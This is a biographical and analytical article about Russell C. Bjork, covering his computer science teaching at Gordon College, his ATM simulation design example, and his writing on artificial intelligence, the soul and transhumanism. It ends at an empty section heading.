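# Russell C. Bjork: Computer Science Teaching at Gordon College and Writing on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Faith

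## Education and career at Gordon College

Russell C. Bjork is professor emeritus of computer science at Gordon College in Wenham, Massachusetts, where he founded the computer science department and taught for more than forty years. He also published a worked example of software design, a simulated automated teller machine (ATM), on the web for others to reuse. In his 2008 article *Artificial Intelligence and the Soul*, he argued that Christian theology does not depend on the claim that artificial persons are impossible.

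Gordon College is a nondenominational Christian liberal arts college. A small group of Christians founded it in Boston in 1889, and in the fall of 2010 it had 1,524 undergraduates, according to Gordon College's *Undergraduate Academic Catalog 2011–2012* (2011). Gordon-Conwell Theological Seminary, in nearby South Hamilton, is a separate institution, formed in 1970 when the College's divinity school merged with the Conwell School of Theology in Philadelphia. The American Scientific Affiliation (ASA), a society of Christians who work in science and technology, published Bjork's article in its journal. Gordon College asks its faculty for scholarship that is "integrally Christian", so a computer scientist who wrote about the soul was doing the kind of work his employer wanted.

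Bjork's article depends on a distinction between weak and strong AI. Weak AI, in his usage, means programs that match or beat human results in a particular domain, with no claim that the program is a person. His examples were Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, the software agents that animated the armies in one of the *Lord of the Rings* films, and the automated scoring that banks use to judge borrowers. Such programs are very effective at their own task but useless at any other. The agents behind the film's armies, for example, cannot play chess. Strong AI is the goal of making an artifact that is intelligent as humans are, an artificial person like the android Commander Data in *Star Trek*. Some researchers, Bjork noted, expect work on weak AI to lead eventually to strong AI, while others are satisfied with weak AI and make no commitment to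 anything further. He thought that weak AI could raise serious ethical questions about which tasks people should entrust to machines, but that questions about the essential nature of humanity came from strong AI.

### From seminary student to professor

Bjork received a BS and an MS in electrical engineering from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1969, and a Master of Divinity (MDiv), the usual degree for people entering the ministry, from Gordon-Conwell in 1982. These dates come from *Department Faculty*, an undated Gordon College web page. None of his degrees is in computer science by name, which was common among people who began teaching the subject when he did.

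Bjork was a seminary student at Gordon-Conwell when Gordon College asked him to teach computer science part-time, and he took the work to help pay for his studies. A student writer told the story in the College's *Computer Science* (2019), an anniversary history of the program. When he started, computer science was a concentration within mathematics. Demand for it was growing, and the College wanted its graduates to be at ease with technology as part of a Christian liberal arts education. It soon gave Bjork a full-time post. If the dates of his degrees are right, he was still about two years short of his MDiv and finished it while working full-time on the faculty.

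Sources differ on when Bjork came to Gordon. Bjork gave the year as 1978 in the author note to his 2008 article, and the department's web page gives the same year. According to the 2019 history, the College first approached him in 1980 and hired him full-time later that year.

Bjork's full-time career at Gordon began in 1980, according to the College's catalogs. The faculty directory in the *Undergraduate Academic Catalog 2008–2009* (2008) lists that year after his title, and according to a footnote, the date marks the beginning of a full-time continuous appointment. The 2011–2012 directory has the same year and footnote.

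The date of his first part-time class is uncertain because the directory dates only full-time appointments. The simplest way to reconcile the sources is to suppose that Bjork counted from his first part-time teaching in 1978, the College counted from 1980, and the student who wrote the history some forty years later treated the two steps as one. This is an inference, but a fairly safe one. The 2008–2009 catalog and the author note date from the same year, so Bjork and the College were giving different starting dates at the same time. Two ways of counting explain this more easily than a lapse of memory does. The department's web page adds little support for 1978, since Bjork may well have supplied the date himself.

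### The computer science program

Gordon College's history of its computer science major also gives conflicting dates for when the major began. The College published the history in November 2019 to mark forty years since the major's launch and fifty since Gordon's first programming course, which would put those events in 1979 and 1969. But according to the same article, computer science was still a mathematics concentration in 1980 and became a separate major in 1983. The two later catalogs do not give a founding date, so the conflict remains unresolved. Perhaps the College counted the forty years from the start of the concentration. If so, and if Bjork was already teaching part-time in 1978, he was there when the concentration began, which would fit the College's description of him as the department's founder better than an arrival in 1980.

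The department began with modest equipment. In the 1980s its students used PDP-12s, single-user computers that Digital Equipment Corporation had introduced in 1969, the year Bjork left MIT. The design was more than a decade old by the time he had a full-time post. In 1995 the department became the first academic program at Gordon with a web page. In 2011 it moved into new laboratories in the Ken Olsen Science Center, named after the founder of Digital Equipment Corporation, who is a trustee emeritus of the College.

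The computer science major stayed small. By November 2019, 183 students had graduated with the degree since it became a separate major in 1983, or about five a year. They worked as engineers, technical writers, project managers, data analysts and professors, and some as translators or missionaries.

By 2011, the computer science program that Bjork founded and led consisted of a few people in a department shared with mathematics. Michael Veatch, a mathematician, chaired the department, and Bjork was coordinator of computer science. Of the department's seven members, only Bjork and Stephen Brinton had titles in computer science alone. Irvin Levy divided his time between computer science and chemistry, and Jonathan Senning between computer science and mathematics.

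Although the group was small, it taught a full major in 2011–2012. Students learned to program in Python, then studied object-oriented design in Java, and were introduced to C++ in a course on data structures and algorithms. They also took discrete mathematics, calculus and a course on computers and society, which dealt with ethical questions from a Christian standpoint. Those in the general concentration, the track for future software developers and graduate students, had to complete a substantial senior project. Gordon College described the program's aim as "lifelong effectiveness, not just for a first job".

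Bjork had so few colleagues that he had to teach a wide range of courses, from Introduction to Programming to the Senior Seminar. He was particularly interested in AI and in Prolog, a programming language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. In 2015 he was teaching data structures and algorithms (Bjork, 2015, *CPS222*), and in 2018 he was teaching the College's course on AI.

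In the syllabus for his hardware course, *CPS311*, Bjork (2021) told students that he wanted them to become more knowledgeable users of computers and did not expect them to learn to design one. The course worked up from binary numbers and logic gates to assembly language (the level of programming closest to the machine's own instructions), and then to processors, memory, and input and output devices. Some of the thirteen laboratory assignments used chips and others used software. Students also practiced binary, octal and hexadecimal notation without a calculator in a program named BINARY, and could repeat the drills as often as they liked before the deadline to improve their scores.

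Homework counted for 30 percent of the grade, laboratories for 26, drills for 4 and examinations for 40. A reasonably complete attempt at a homework problem earned substantial credit even when the answer was wrong. Bjork added "You know better. Just don't!" below the College's formal policy on academic dishonesty.

In 2015 the College brought the program closer to the software industry by hiring Russ Tuck, who had spent eleven years at Google, where he led the launch of Gmail and managed the group that kept it running reliably. In Gordon College's *Google Engineer, Historical Theologian, Cognitive Psychologist* (2015), Tuck said that after more than twenty years in technology companies, he felt called to prepare Christian students to enter them as good engineers and as witnesses to their faith. The 2019 history mentions his hiring as one of the landmarks of Bjork's career.

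In 2016 the department started an intensive summer practicum. The practicum and GoCo Tech Labs, an extracurricular program, gave students practice writing software that the campus could use. One student redesigned Gordon 360, a College software platform.

### Work as worship

Bjork also gave his clearest public statement about the purpose of this work in 2019. He told Gordon College that, technical skill aside, its students are distinctive because they see their work as a form of worship and find joy in creating. He said a programmer needs to love the work and to "recognize your place in God's created order". In the same article, Tuck similarly said that God is the real creator and that people make things out of the pieces God gives them.

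These short remarks in an alumni feature are not a theory of programming, but they agree with the end of the 2008 article, where Bjork wrote that work in AI can be a legitimate part of the task God gives humanity in Genesis, provided those who do it have the right motives. In both places he treated making things as a proper human activity under God rather than a rivalry with God.

### Retirement

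The date of Bjork's retirement is less certain than the date of his appointment. In the fall of 2018, Bjork (2018) was teaching the AI course. In November 2019, the College wrote that retirement was "on the horizon", but he was still teaching in the fall of 2021, when his hardware course with the thirteen laboratories had two laboratory sections every Tuesday. The latest evidence of his teaching is a spring 2023 syllabus for CPS122, the College's course in object-oriented software development, which lists Bjork (2023) as the professor.

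He has since become emeritus. Gordon College's *Russell Bjork*, his current page on the College's website, gives his title as Professor Emeritus of Computer Science but no retirement date. Gordon College's *School of Science & Health Faculty*, which dates from 2024 or later because it mentions a colleague who arrived in 2024, still lists him as "Professor of Computer Science", but the titles on that list are evidently not up to date. It also lists Peter Iltis as a professor of kinesiology, without "emeritus", although Gordon College's *Retiring Faculty Profess Lessons from the Classroom* (2021) profiled Iltis among the College's retiring professors. The list is therefore poor evidence that Bjork was still on the regular faculty in 2024.

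Bjork most likely retired in 2023 or later. He may have retired earlier, since retired professors sometimes teach a course or two, and a syllabus would not necessarily show that they had retired. Either way, he was still teaching at Gordon about 43 years after his full-time appointment, and perhaps 45 years after his first class there. By the time of the later faculty list, Tuck was directing the College's programs in mathematics, computer science and data science.

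## The ATM simulation as a teaching example

In 1996 Bjork wrote a set of web pages for his course in object-oriented software development at Gordon College. They follow one program, a simulated ATM, from a statement of requirements to finished code. He wrote on the opening page, *Introduction*, that he believed "students would benefit from seeing a complete example" of the method applied to a single problem. His remark suggests that students seldom see one. A student who meets each technique in a separate small exercise may learn to draw every kind of diagram without learning how one leads to the next.

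Object-oriented design means planning a program as a set of objects, each holding its own data and the operations on that data. In the ATM program, for example, one object represents the cash dispenser. It records how much cash is in the machine and has operations for checking whether there is enough and for dispensing it. Other parts of the program use those operations instead of keeping their own count, so a programmer can change how the dispenser works without rewriting everything else. A class is the description from which a program makes objects of one kind. Programmers say that one object "sends a message" to another when it uses one of the other's operations.

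### A withdrawal, from requirements to code

The example begins with Gordon College's *Requirements Statement for Example ATM System*, a page of plain English. The machine has a card reader, a keyboard and display, a slot for deposit envelopes, a cash dispenser, a receipt printer and a key-operated switch for the operator. Customers can withdraw, deposit or transfer money, or check a balance. Withdrawals must be in multiples of $20, and the bank must approve each one before the machine dispenses cash. The machine must also print a receipt and keep an internal log, which may contain card numbers and dollar amounts but never a PIN. The requirements don't cover the software on the bank's computer.

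The use cases come next, each a step-by-step account of one thing people do with the system. The original version of *Use Cases for Example ATM System* (Bjork, 1996) describes a withdrawal in which the customer picks an account and then an amount from menus. The machine checks that it has enough cash and sends the card number, PIN, account and amount to the bank. If the bank approves, the machine dispenses the cash and prints a receipt. The bank finishes debiting the account only after the machine reports that the withdrawal is complete.

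Bjork later simplified that last step in the requirements, so that a withdrawal is complete as soon as the bank approves it and only a deposit needs a second message. If the machine jammed after approval, a customer could be charged for cash that never came out. The log is meant to help the bank resolve such hardware failures.

Bjork then wrote initial test cases, which he used to add detail to the use cases. On the Gordon College page that lists them, he noted that some writers would use such tests instead of use cases. Seven of the tests concern withdrawals. One checks that a legitimate request produces the right cash, receipt and log entries. Others cover a machine that is short of cash, an account with too little money, and a customer who presses "Cancel" at either of two menus. He left thorough testing "as an exercise to the reader".

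The next task is to find the classes. In *Analysis Classes*, Bjork (2000) sorted the candidates into boundary objects, which represent parts of the machine such as the dispenser and the printer; entity objects, which represent information such as the data on a card; and controller objects, which run the use cases. A withdrawal is a controller object and also a kind of transaction. A general Transaction class contains what all four services have in common, and the Withdrawal class adds only what is specific to withdrawals.

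Bjork used CRC (class, responsibility, collaborator) cards to divide the work among these classes. Each card has a class's name at the top, its duties on the left, and the other classes it needs for them on the right. In Gordon College's *CRC Cards for ATM Example*, the Withdrawal class has one duty, to perform the operations specific to a withdrawal. Its collaborators are the customer console, the cash dispenser, the message to the bank, and the receipt. The cash dispenser's duties are to track the cash on hand, report whether there is enough, and dispense it.

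Students acted out this stage in class, according to Gordon College's *Identifying Responsibilities; CRC Cards* (2007), a set of lecture notes for CS211. The notes are unsigned, but Bjork probably wrote them, since they refer to "my CRC cards". Several students each played a class, and a student who needed a job done had to ask the student playing the right collaborator. One question was which class should start a session when a customer inserts a card. Session cannot do it, because no session object exists yet. In Bjork's design, the card reader informs the ATM object, which then creates the session. According to the notes, there is no single best way to assign the duties.

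The simulation's overall class diagram shows only class names and the links between them, and Bjork left out some links to keep it readable. Interaction diagrams trace the messages that pass between objects during a use case. UML (Unified Modeling Language), a standard notation for software diagrams, had two types at the time. Bjork used sequence diagrams for the main use cases and collaboration diagrams for withdrawals and the other specific transactions. He admitted in Gordon College's *Interaction Diagrams for Example ATM System* that he used both mainly to show students each type.

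In the detailed design, the duties on the cards become methods, which are the operations a programmer writes, and each class gets attributes, which are the data it holds. The Withdrawal class has two attributes, the account and the amount, and two main methods. One collects the details from the customer, and the other completes the transaction once the bank approves it.

The resulting Java code is short. In *Withdrawal.java*, Bjork (2001) offered the customer five amounts, from $20 to $200. All five are multiples of $20, so the menu enforces that requirement. If the dispenser holds too little cash, the screen shows "Insufficient cash available" and the menu again, whereas in the 1996 use case the withdrawal failed. Once the customer chooses an amount the dispenser can supply, one method builds the message to the bank, and another completes the withdrawal by dispensing the cash and preparing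 the receipt.

### Three state machines

In *State Charts for Example ATM System*, Bjork (2000) added state diagrams for three controllers, ATM, Session and Transaction, whose behavior was complex enough to need them. He drew each controller as a finite state machine, which is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them by fixed rules. He then wrote each class's main method to match its diagram.

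| Class | Method | States |
|---|---|---|
| ATM | run() | off; idle; serving a customer |
| Session | performSession() | reading the card; reading the PIN; choosing a transaction; performing it; ejecting the card; finished |
| Transaction | performTransaction() | getting the details; sending them to the bank; handling an invalid PIN; completing the transaction; printing the receipt; offering another transaction |

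The three state machines run one inside another. In *ATM.java* (Bjork, 2001), the program waits in the idle state until a customer inserts a card or the operator turns the switch off. Inserting a card starts a session, and the ATM stays in its serving state until the session ends. In *Session.java* (Bjork, 2001), the session reads the card and PIN and displays the transaction menu. If the customer chooses a withdrawal, the session creates a Withdrawal object and stays in its performing state while the withdrawal goes through its own states.

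The order of these states enforces Bjork's requirement that the bank approve a withdrawal before any cash comes out. In *Transaction.java*, Bjork (2001) has the machine dispense cash in the completing state, which the program can reach only after the bank has approved the request. If the account holds too little money, the program skips that state, displays the bank's explanation, and offers the customer another transaction.

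When the PIN is wrong, the customer must re-enter it, and the program resends the request to the bank with the new number. After three failed re-entries, the machine keeps the card, and the session skips the state that ejects the card and goes to its finished state. The requirements allow "three tries", but the code counts only re-entries, so a customer gets four attempts. The test cases also count re-entries, which suggests that the requirement was loosely worded and that the code does what Bjork intended.

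Bjork kept the simulation simple where detail would not have helped his students. In *ATMMain.java*, Bjork (2001) assigned the machine to the "First National Bank of Podunk" and added a comment that the program was not really communicating with a bank. Gordon College's CS211 notes, *State Diagrams in UML* (2007), point out that the network connection in a real system would probably need a state diagram as well.

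### Gaps and corrections

In his introduction to the finished site, Bjork acknowledged that he had not got everything right in order, as a polished example might lead students to think good designers do. He explained that the design documents and the code agree partly because writing the code had shown him that the design needed slight changes, and in some cases he had altered the documents to fit the code. He insisted that most of the design had come first, since the purpose of the documents is to guide the coding. In Gordon College's *Class Diagram for Example ATM System*, he also wrote that object-oriented design in general is not a "waterfall", in which each stage is finished before the next begins, because discoveries made while coding can change the overall design.

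He was also frank about the limits of his knowledge. In 1998, two years after first developing the system, he added an interaction diagram for a withdrawal and wrote beside it, "I'm still learning, too!" (Gordon College, *ATM Simulation Transaction Interaction Diagram*, 1998). He conceded that the program did not entirely match the diagram. When he later rewrote the site in UML, he asked experts for advice and said he was revising the pages partly to learn the notation. He also acknowledged that the example had more diagrams than a project of its size needed, because he wanted to illustrate as many types as he could.

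The program omits one of its stated requirements, and Bjork invited readers to find it, joking that such a thing would never happen in real life. The missing requirement, identified in Gordon College's *Maintenance*, a page of suggested changes, is that the log should have an entry each time the machine starts up or shuts down. The gap already appears on the CRC cards, where the card for the log has duties for messages to the bank, the bank's responses, cash and envelopes, but none for starting up or shutting down. Accordingly, the startup code gets the opening cash total from the operator and connects to the bank without logging anything. Whether Bjork planned the omission or noticed it afterward and put it to use, it makes a good exercise because a student has to correct several documents as well as the code.

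The other suggested changes, such as a dispenser that holds $5 bills as well as $20 bills and a loan payment option, also require changes throughout the design. By 2007 Bjork had added a security problem that was not on his 2001 list. A customer might take the cash and leave without answering whether they want another transaction. The simulated machine waits indefinitely for an answer, with the card inside and the PIN already entered, so the next person in line could withdraw money from the account. Real machines usually beep and then eject the card, and Bjork asked students what they would have to change in the requirements, design and code to add the same protection.

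### Versions and courses

The 1996 version was written in C++ for a junior-level course called "Object Oriented Software Development with C++". Bjork followed the methods in Cay Horstmann's course textbook, but it did not cover object-oriented analysis, so he had to bring in material from elsewhere. Only people on Gordon's internal network could run the program, and Gordon College's *ATM Simulation Executable Demo* recommended a particular model of DEC terminal.

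In September 1997 he added a Java version and made changes that others had suggested during the year. He explained in Gordon College's *An Example of Object-Oriented Design* (1997) that he kept the two programs as parallel as he could so that readers could compare the languages. The Java version ran as an applet, a small program inside a web page, so anyone with a suitable browser could try it. The course itself still used C++.

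In the major revision of 2000 and 2001, Bjork dropped C++, redrew the diagrams in UML and reorganized the process around a simplified version of the one that UML's main designers, Ivar Jacobson, Grady Booch and James Rumbaugh, had published in 1999. He chose Java alone partly because its threads let parts of a program run at the same time, a feature with no direct counterpart in C++ itself. By then Gordon had moved the object-oriented design course from the junior to the sophomore year, and the subject had become part of the groundwork for later courses.

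In 2002 Bjork changed the order of the steps but little of their content. Gordon College's *Introduction* to the 2000–2001 version had placed the state diagrams in the analysis stage, before the CRC cards, and the class diagram at the end of the overall design. The new order put the class diagram straight after the cards, followed by the state and interaction diagrams. Students now identified the program's parts before studying how those parts behaved over time. This changed how Bjork taught the course but is not evidence of a wider change in the curriculum.

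The example remained in use for years. The CS211 lectures of September 2007 used it throughout, and students applied the same techniques to their own project, software for a video store. They worked out, for instance, the states a video can be in: on the shelf, checked out, on hold for a customer, or waiting on a rack to be sold. Bjork also wrote a worked example in the same style for an even smaller problem, a very simple address book.

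### License and reuse

Bjork kept the copyright but let anyone reproduce the pages for noncommercial educational purposes, and he offered the whole site, including the Java source code, as a download. He hoped it would help other teachers who were starting, as he was, to teach object-oriented methods.

MERLOT, an online catalog of teaching materials, has an entry titled *ATM Simulation* for a website that matches Bjork's. The entry marks the site as selected for peer review, which does not mean it passed. All three comments are from students. One liked that the example was easy for most people to understand and found that the pages did not assume a strong grasp of Java. Another warned that it was "not a 15-minute site".

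Courses elsewhere also seem to have used the example. Kamran Sartipi gave students a *Software Requirement Specification (SRS) for the Automated Banking Machine* whose opening matches Bjork's nearly word for word, down to the key-operated switch. McMaster University's *Final ABM system Testing* (2009), a marking sheet for what appears to be the same project, places the course at McMaster, in Canada, in the fall of 2009. An exercise on the website of Philadelphia University, in Jordan, has use cases that closely resemble Bjork's. Both instructors probably drew on his pages, directly or through someone else's copy, but two cases are too few to show that the example was widely influential.

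## The American Scientific Affiliation and the 2008 article on AI and the soul

Bjork joined the American Scientific Affiliation (ASA) in 1985, according to the author note to his 2008 article. The society, founded in 1941, had moved its office from Illinois to Ipswich, Massachusetts, near Gordon College, in the summer of 1981. Its new executive director, Robert Herrmann, found a house near the College and planned to teach there part-time, according to the ASA's *Newsletter* (1981). By 1984, ASA staff were using a modem to update membership files and print labels on the College's PDP-11/70 computer. Bjork may have come to the society through these ties, but no document connects him with them.

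No document shows that Bjork held an office in the ASA or spoke at one of its meetings. Gordon College hosted the annual meeting in August 2000, but the schedule and list of papers in the American Scientific Affiliation's *The Oceans* (2000) do not include his name. The College hosted again in 2018, and the American Scientific Affiliation's *ASA 2018 Annual Meeting* (2018) web page does not list him among the organizers. The society also elects some members as Fellows for their work on science and religion, but he was not one of the five chosen in 2008, the year of his article, according to the American Scientific Affiliation's *Newsletter* (2008).

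Bjork's known contributions are all in the society's journal, *Perspectives on Science and Christian Faith* (PSCF). He published the article on AI in 2008 and an article on technology and death in June 2020. In September 2023 he reviewed a theological book on human enhancement. He thought the Christian public would gain more from a second book by the same author, written for nonspecialists. He signed the review as professor emeritus, so he had retired by then.

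### Turing's objection and Dembski's admission

In the 2008 article, Bjork set out to answer two claims that Christian belief conflicts with intelligent machines. One was the "Theological Objection" that the mathematician Alan Turing listed in his 1950 paper on thinking machines. According to this objection, thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God gives to men and women but not to animals or machines. Turing did not accept the objection and replied that an omnipotent God could also give a soul to a machine. Bjork thought this reply would probably not persuade anyone who held the view.

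The other statement had appeared in PSCF itself, in William Dembski's *Conflating Matter and Mind* (1991), which defended an earlier article against its critics. Dembski, who later became a leading advocate of intelligent design, admitted that his theology "would crumble with the advent of intelligent machines". He regarded it as an open scientific question whether computation could capture intelligence. He accepted that a machine with a broad enough range of intellectual abilities would settle the matter, but he felt secure because he saw no such machine coming.

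Dembski also objected on religious grounds to the view, held by some Christians, that the brain fully determines the mind. He wrote that if humans were only carbon-based machines, he would look for another religion, because only a great creature can properly worship a great God. Bjork's position is close to the view Dembski rejected.

The American Scientific Affiliation (ASA) could publish both men's work because it takes no side in such disputes. Its executive director, Randall Isaac, wrote in its newsletter in 2008 that the ASA allowed honest disagreement within the central doctrines of the faith.

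Bjork explained the question but gave no personal reason for writing about it. His degrees in engineering and divinity and his decades of teaching computer science prepared him well for the subject, and may well have led him to it.

### The origin of persons

Bjork followed the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker in defining a person as a being with a first-person perspective, one that can think of itself as an individual facing a world. He preferred "person" to "intelligent", which applies to some animals, and to "human", which leaves out God and the angels. He then asked whether the Bible rules out a person made by engineers.

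The main text is Genesis 2:7, in which God forms man of dust and breathes into his nostrils the breath of life, and man becomes "a living soul". Many Christians see two acts of creation here, one for the body and one for an immaterial soul. If they are right, engineers can make only the material part of a person, and so cannot make an artificial person.

Bjork thought this interpretation required words that are not in the verse. In the text, God makes man, not just his body, out of dust, and man becomes a living soul rather than receiving one. The Hebrew phrase for "living soul", *nephesh hayah*, occurs six times in the first two chapters of Genesis, and the other five refer to animals. The phrase for "breath of life" next appears in the story of the flood, where it refers to every creature that drowned.

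As an alternative, Bjork proposed emergence, in which a complex system has properties that its parts lack. For example, the flight of a flock arises from the behavior of many birds, and nobody could predict it by studying one bird. He suggested that personhood arises similarly from the interaction of neurons. This would explain why brain injury and Alzheimer's disease can severely damage a mind and why anesthesia seems to switch consciousness off. The mind's dependence on the brain is hard to understand if the mind is a separate substance with a separate origin.

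A Christian can accept emergence and still believe that the soul is immaterial. The philosopher William Hasker, whose definition of emergence Bjork quoted, is a dualist who holds that the brain produces a mind distinct from it.

Bjork compared emergence with the two traditional Christian accounts of where souls come from. Soul creationism is the view that God makes each soul directly, usually at conception. Traducianism is the view that souls pass from parents to children along with the body. Traducians have argued that soul creationism makes God responsible for evil, because he must either create a soul already inclined to sin or put a pure soul into a body that will corrupt it. Bjork used the same argument to support emergence, which also derives a child's personhood from the parents. He added that emergence gives some account of how this happens, whereas traducians must explain how a physical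 act passes on an immaterial soul.

Bjork also appealed to identical twins, who begin as one embryo. If the soul is present from conception, either the embryo has two souls from the start or its one soul splits. Emergence avoids the problem because the embryo divides long before a person develops. But he noted that some soul creationists think God creates the soul after conception, and their view can also avoid the problem. He did not explain how a tendency to sin would pass from parent to child through the growth of a brain.

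The comparison therefore makes emergence a reasonable option for Christians but doesn't refute the other views, and Bjork claimed little more than that. He pointed out that Augustine, who studied the question more thoroughly than any other church father, never chose between the two traditional views. Bjork concluded that if the Bible leaves the origin of the soul open, there seems to be no theological reason in principle why personhood could not emerge from a sufficiently complex artifact.

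The move from brains to artifacts is the weakest part of the argument. In Hasker's definition, mental properties appear when "appropriate material constituents" stand in highly complex relationships. Bjork mentions the complexity in his conclusion but omits the condition about materials. A reader can consistently believe that minds emerge from neurons and deny that they could emerge from silicon. Hasker also required that the new properties not be derivable from the laws governing simpler arrangements of matter. Engineers design digital computers so that their behavior follows from rules for their parts, which gives a strict follower of Hasker a second reason for doubt.

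Bjork could reply that he was removing only a theological barrier. He said he was not claiming that an artificial person was technically possible, and which materials are appropriate is a question for science and philosophy. This reply defends his conclusion but also shows how modest it is. A soul creationist still has a stake in the matter, even if Christian theology as a whole does not.

### Human worth and the image of God

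If artificial persons are possible, human beings might seem less special. After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov took comfort that the machine had not enjoyed winning. Bjork asked what would happen if a machine did enjoy it.

He considered three answers. The first was to deny that such a machine could exist, as Dembski had, but Bjork doubted that this position would hold in the long run. The second was to accept that humans are machines and nothing special. The roboticist Rodney Brooks said he believed this about his own children, yet he loved them unconditionally and admitted that his beliefs were inconsistent. Bjork chose the third, which was to separate human worth from uniqueness. Human beings matter because of God's relationship to them and his purpose for them, whatever they are made of. He compared the worry about artificial persons to a child's fear that its parents will love it less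 when a sibling is born.

A similar argument had already appeared in the exchange over Dembski's work. Gregory Clark (1991), in *Response to William Dembski's "Converting Matter into Mind"*, thought the dispute depended on the notion of value, and he objected that Dembski had not proved that being valuable to God means being intelligent. Dembski answered that he had not tried to prove it. When he said that materialism lowers human value, he mainly meant how he valued himself, not necessarily how God valued him. Bjork's account of worth therefore answers only part of Dembski's complaint. It explains how God could value a creature made entirely of matter, but Dembski's difficulty was that he would not want to worship if he were such a creature.

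The image of God raises a separate problem. According to Genesis, God made humans in his image, and Bjork agreed that it seems idolatrous for fallen humans to manufacture something in that image. However, he denied that every artificial person would have to bear it. He suggested that being in God's image may require rationality and something more. In that case an artificial person could be rational without being in God's image, just as a creature can be mortal without being human.

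The logic is sound, but it depends on what the image of God is. Bjork declined to argue for any one interpretation, and he acknowledged that a conflict remains if rationality is all or part of the image, a view he attributed to Thomas Aquinas in a note. Many Christians follow Aquinas on this point, and they cannot use Bjork's solution.

### Embodied machines and false hopes

Bjork found no theological ban on strong AI and then asked whether the Bible offers any guidance on how to pursue it. Early researchers mostly worked on symbolic AI, which treats intelligence as the manipulation of symbols by rules, regardless of the hardware that runs it. Bjork thought this resembled Plato's separation of mind and body more than the biblical picture, in which God makes humans from dust and gives them physical brains.

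He saw a better match in neural networks, programs that evolve by a process modeled on natural selection, and Brooks's behavior-based robotics. Brooks wanted robots to have bodies and to deal with the world directly rather than through abstract descriptions of it.

This preference is hard to reconcile with the rest of the article. If the physical basis of a mind matters as much as Bjork suggested here, there is less reason to expect a person to emerge from a computer. Neural networks do not remove this difficulty. Bjork conceded in a note that neurons are analog, while researchers almost always simulate neural networks on digital computers. A simulated network is also a computation that could run on different hardware, so it is closer to symbolic AI in this respect than his contrast implies.

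Bjork's warning about motives applies to any engineering method. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected superintelligent machines to solve humanity's oldest problems and give people a kind of immortality by copying their minds into computers. Bjork called such hopes idolatry because those who hold them look to something other than God for deliverance. He also argued that living forever in humanity's present fallen condition would be hell.

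He developed this criticism twelve years later. The journal had circulated a draft essay by David Winyard (2019), *Transhumanism*, an engineer's study of the movement that seeks to enhance human life fundamentally through technology. Bjork's response was one of four articles on the subject listed in Perspectives on Science and Christian Faith's *June 2020 Index* (2020). Bjork (2020), in *Will Transhumanism Solve Death?*, first tested the proposed technologies by the movement's own standards:

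- Longer life through medicine would not prevent most deaths from accident or violence, and it would only postpone the rest.
- Freezing the dead would still require some other technology to revive and cure them.
- A computer simulation of a dead person might console relatives, but it would lack many of the memories and private thoughts that made up that person.
- A copy of the brain, with regular backups, might in theory deal with every cause of death. It would have to capture about 100 billion neurons and their connections, and someone would have to keep the computers running forever.

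His main objection was again theological. He argued that people are already "dead" in their relationship with God, and that treating only physical death is like giving aspirin for the pain of a curable but fatal disease. He did not object to medicine, which he thought could be a form of obedience to God. Some Christian transhumanists expect technology to bring about the resurrection promised in the Bible, and he asked them what would happen to people who died before the technology existed.

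The two articles are consistent because they address different questions. In 2008 Bjork accepted that an artifact might be a new person, while in 2020 he denied that a simulation would preserve an existing person.

### Objections

In September 2008, PSCF printed a letter from David Siemens, a Fellow of the ASA, about Bjork's article. Siemens began with Bjork's quotation from Psalm 8, in which God makes man a little lower than "the heavenly beings". He argued that the Hebrew word should be translated "God", and that strong AI would therefore aim to produce an image of an image of God, and a fallen one. He asked whether the result would be mortal or could last forever with new parts and updated programs. He also distinguished a device that performs tasks quickly from one that consciously makes moral decisions, and he doubted that digital hardware could ever adequately imitate the analog brain.

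No printed reply by Bjork has been found, but his article answers some of these points. The translation hardly affects his use of the psalm, which he cited because the psalmist asks why God cares for human beings and never names a quality in them that would explain it. As for copying a fallen image, he had already separated personhood from the image of God, and in a note he assumed that sin would affect anything humans made. He also imagined God offering redemption to artificial persons, purely as a thought experiment. He did not discuss how long such a being would last.

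Siemens's point about moral decisions is harder to answer. Bjork's definition of a person requires self-awareness but does not mention moral choice, and he never explained how self-awareness would lead to moral choice. On hardware, he could only repeat that theology does not settle what digital machines can do.

The philosopher Bruce Reichenbach later raised a similar but broader objection. According to *Humans, Religion, and Normativity*, an introduction to an issue of the journal *Zygon*, Reichenbach asked where in strong AI one could find intentional action and the giving of moral justifications, and concluded that strong AI is incompatible with a Christian understanding of personhood.

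Reichenbach and Bjork disagree partly because they have different requirements for being a person. Bjork could add moral reasoning to his definition, so that a machine without it would not count as strong AI. The question would then be whether any machine could reason morally, and Bjork offered no argument that one could. But to rule out the possibility Bjork left open, Reichenbach would have to show that no artifact could ever act for reasons of its own, not only that existing machines lack moral reasoning.

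Christian writers continued to discuss AI. The index in *Perspectives on Science and Christian Faith* (2019) lists three articles on the subject in the June 2019 issue, none by Bjork. ISCAST, an Australian organization concerned with Christianity and science, published the special issue *Artificial and Spiritual Intelligence* (2025), which grew out of a 2023 conference. It is unclear whether any of these writers drew on Bjork's 2008 article.

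### The technical remarks in 2026

Bjork's remarks about technology were partly right. He was right that symbolic methods were poorly suited to tasks such as telling a dog from a cat, and neural networks, which he favored, have since prevailed. But he listed natural language among the problems suited to symbolic methods, and neural networks have prevailed there too. The change came quickly. In *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence*, one of the 2019 articles, Scott Hawley judged that AI already far exceeded what most people had thought possible ten years earlier, about when Bjork was writing.

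The case for embodiment looks weaker when applied to engineering. Language models learn largely from text, without a body, yet general-purpose models can now control a simulated humanoid robot. Brooks wanted to build intelligence up from direct contact with the world, but these models acquired much of their ability before they had any such contact. This suggests that machines need not be embodied to be capable, though it does not affect the biblical claim that humans are embodied creatures.

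Such models are also harder to classify as weak or strong AI. In 2008, Bjork could describe existing programs as useless outside their own domain. A model that can both converse and control a robot does not fit that description, but its success at these tasks does not show that it has a first-person perspective, which Bjork required of a person.

Dembski instead asked for a broad range of intellectual abilities, and by that measure the machines he thought were nowhere in sight in 1991 are now much closer. Bjork wrote in 2008 that Dembski's reassurance was still as true as when he gave it, but it is not true now. A Christian who relied on it would need another answer, such as Bjork's view that human worth never depended on the failure of AI.

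## The artificial intelligence course

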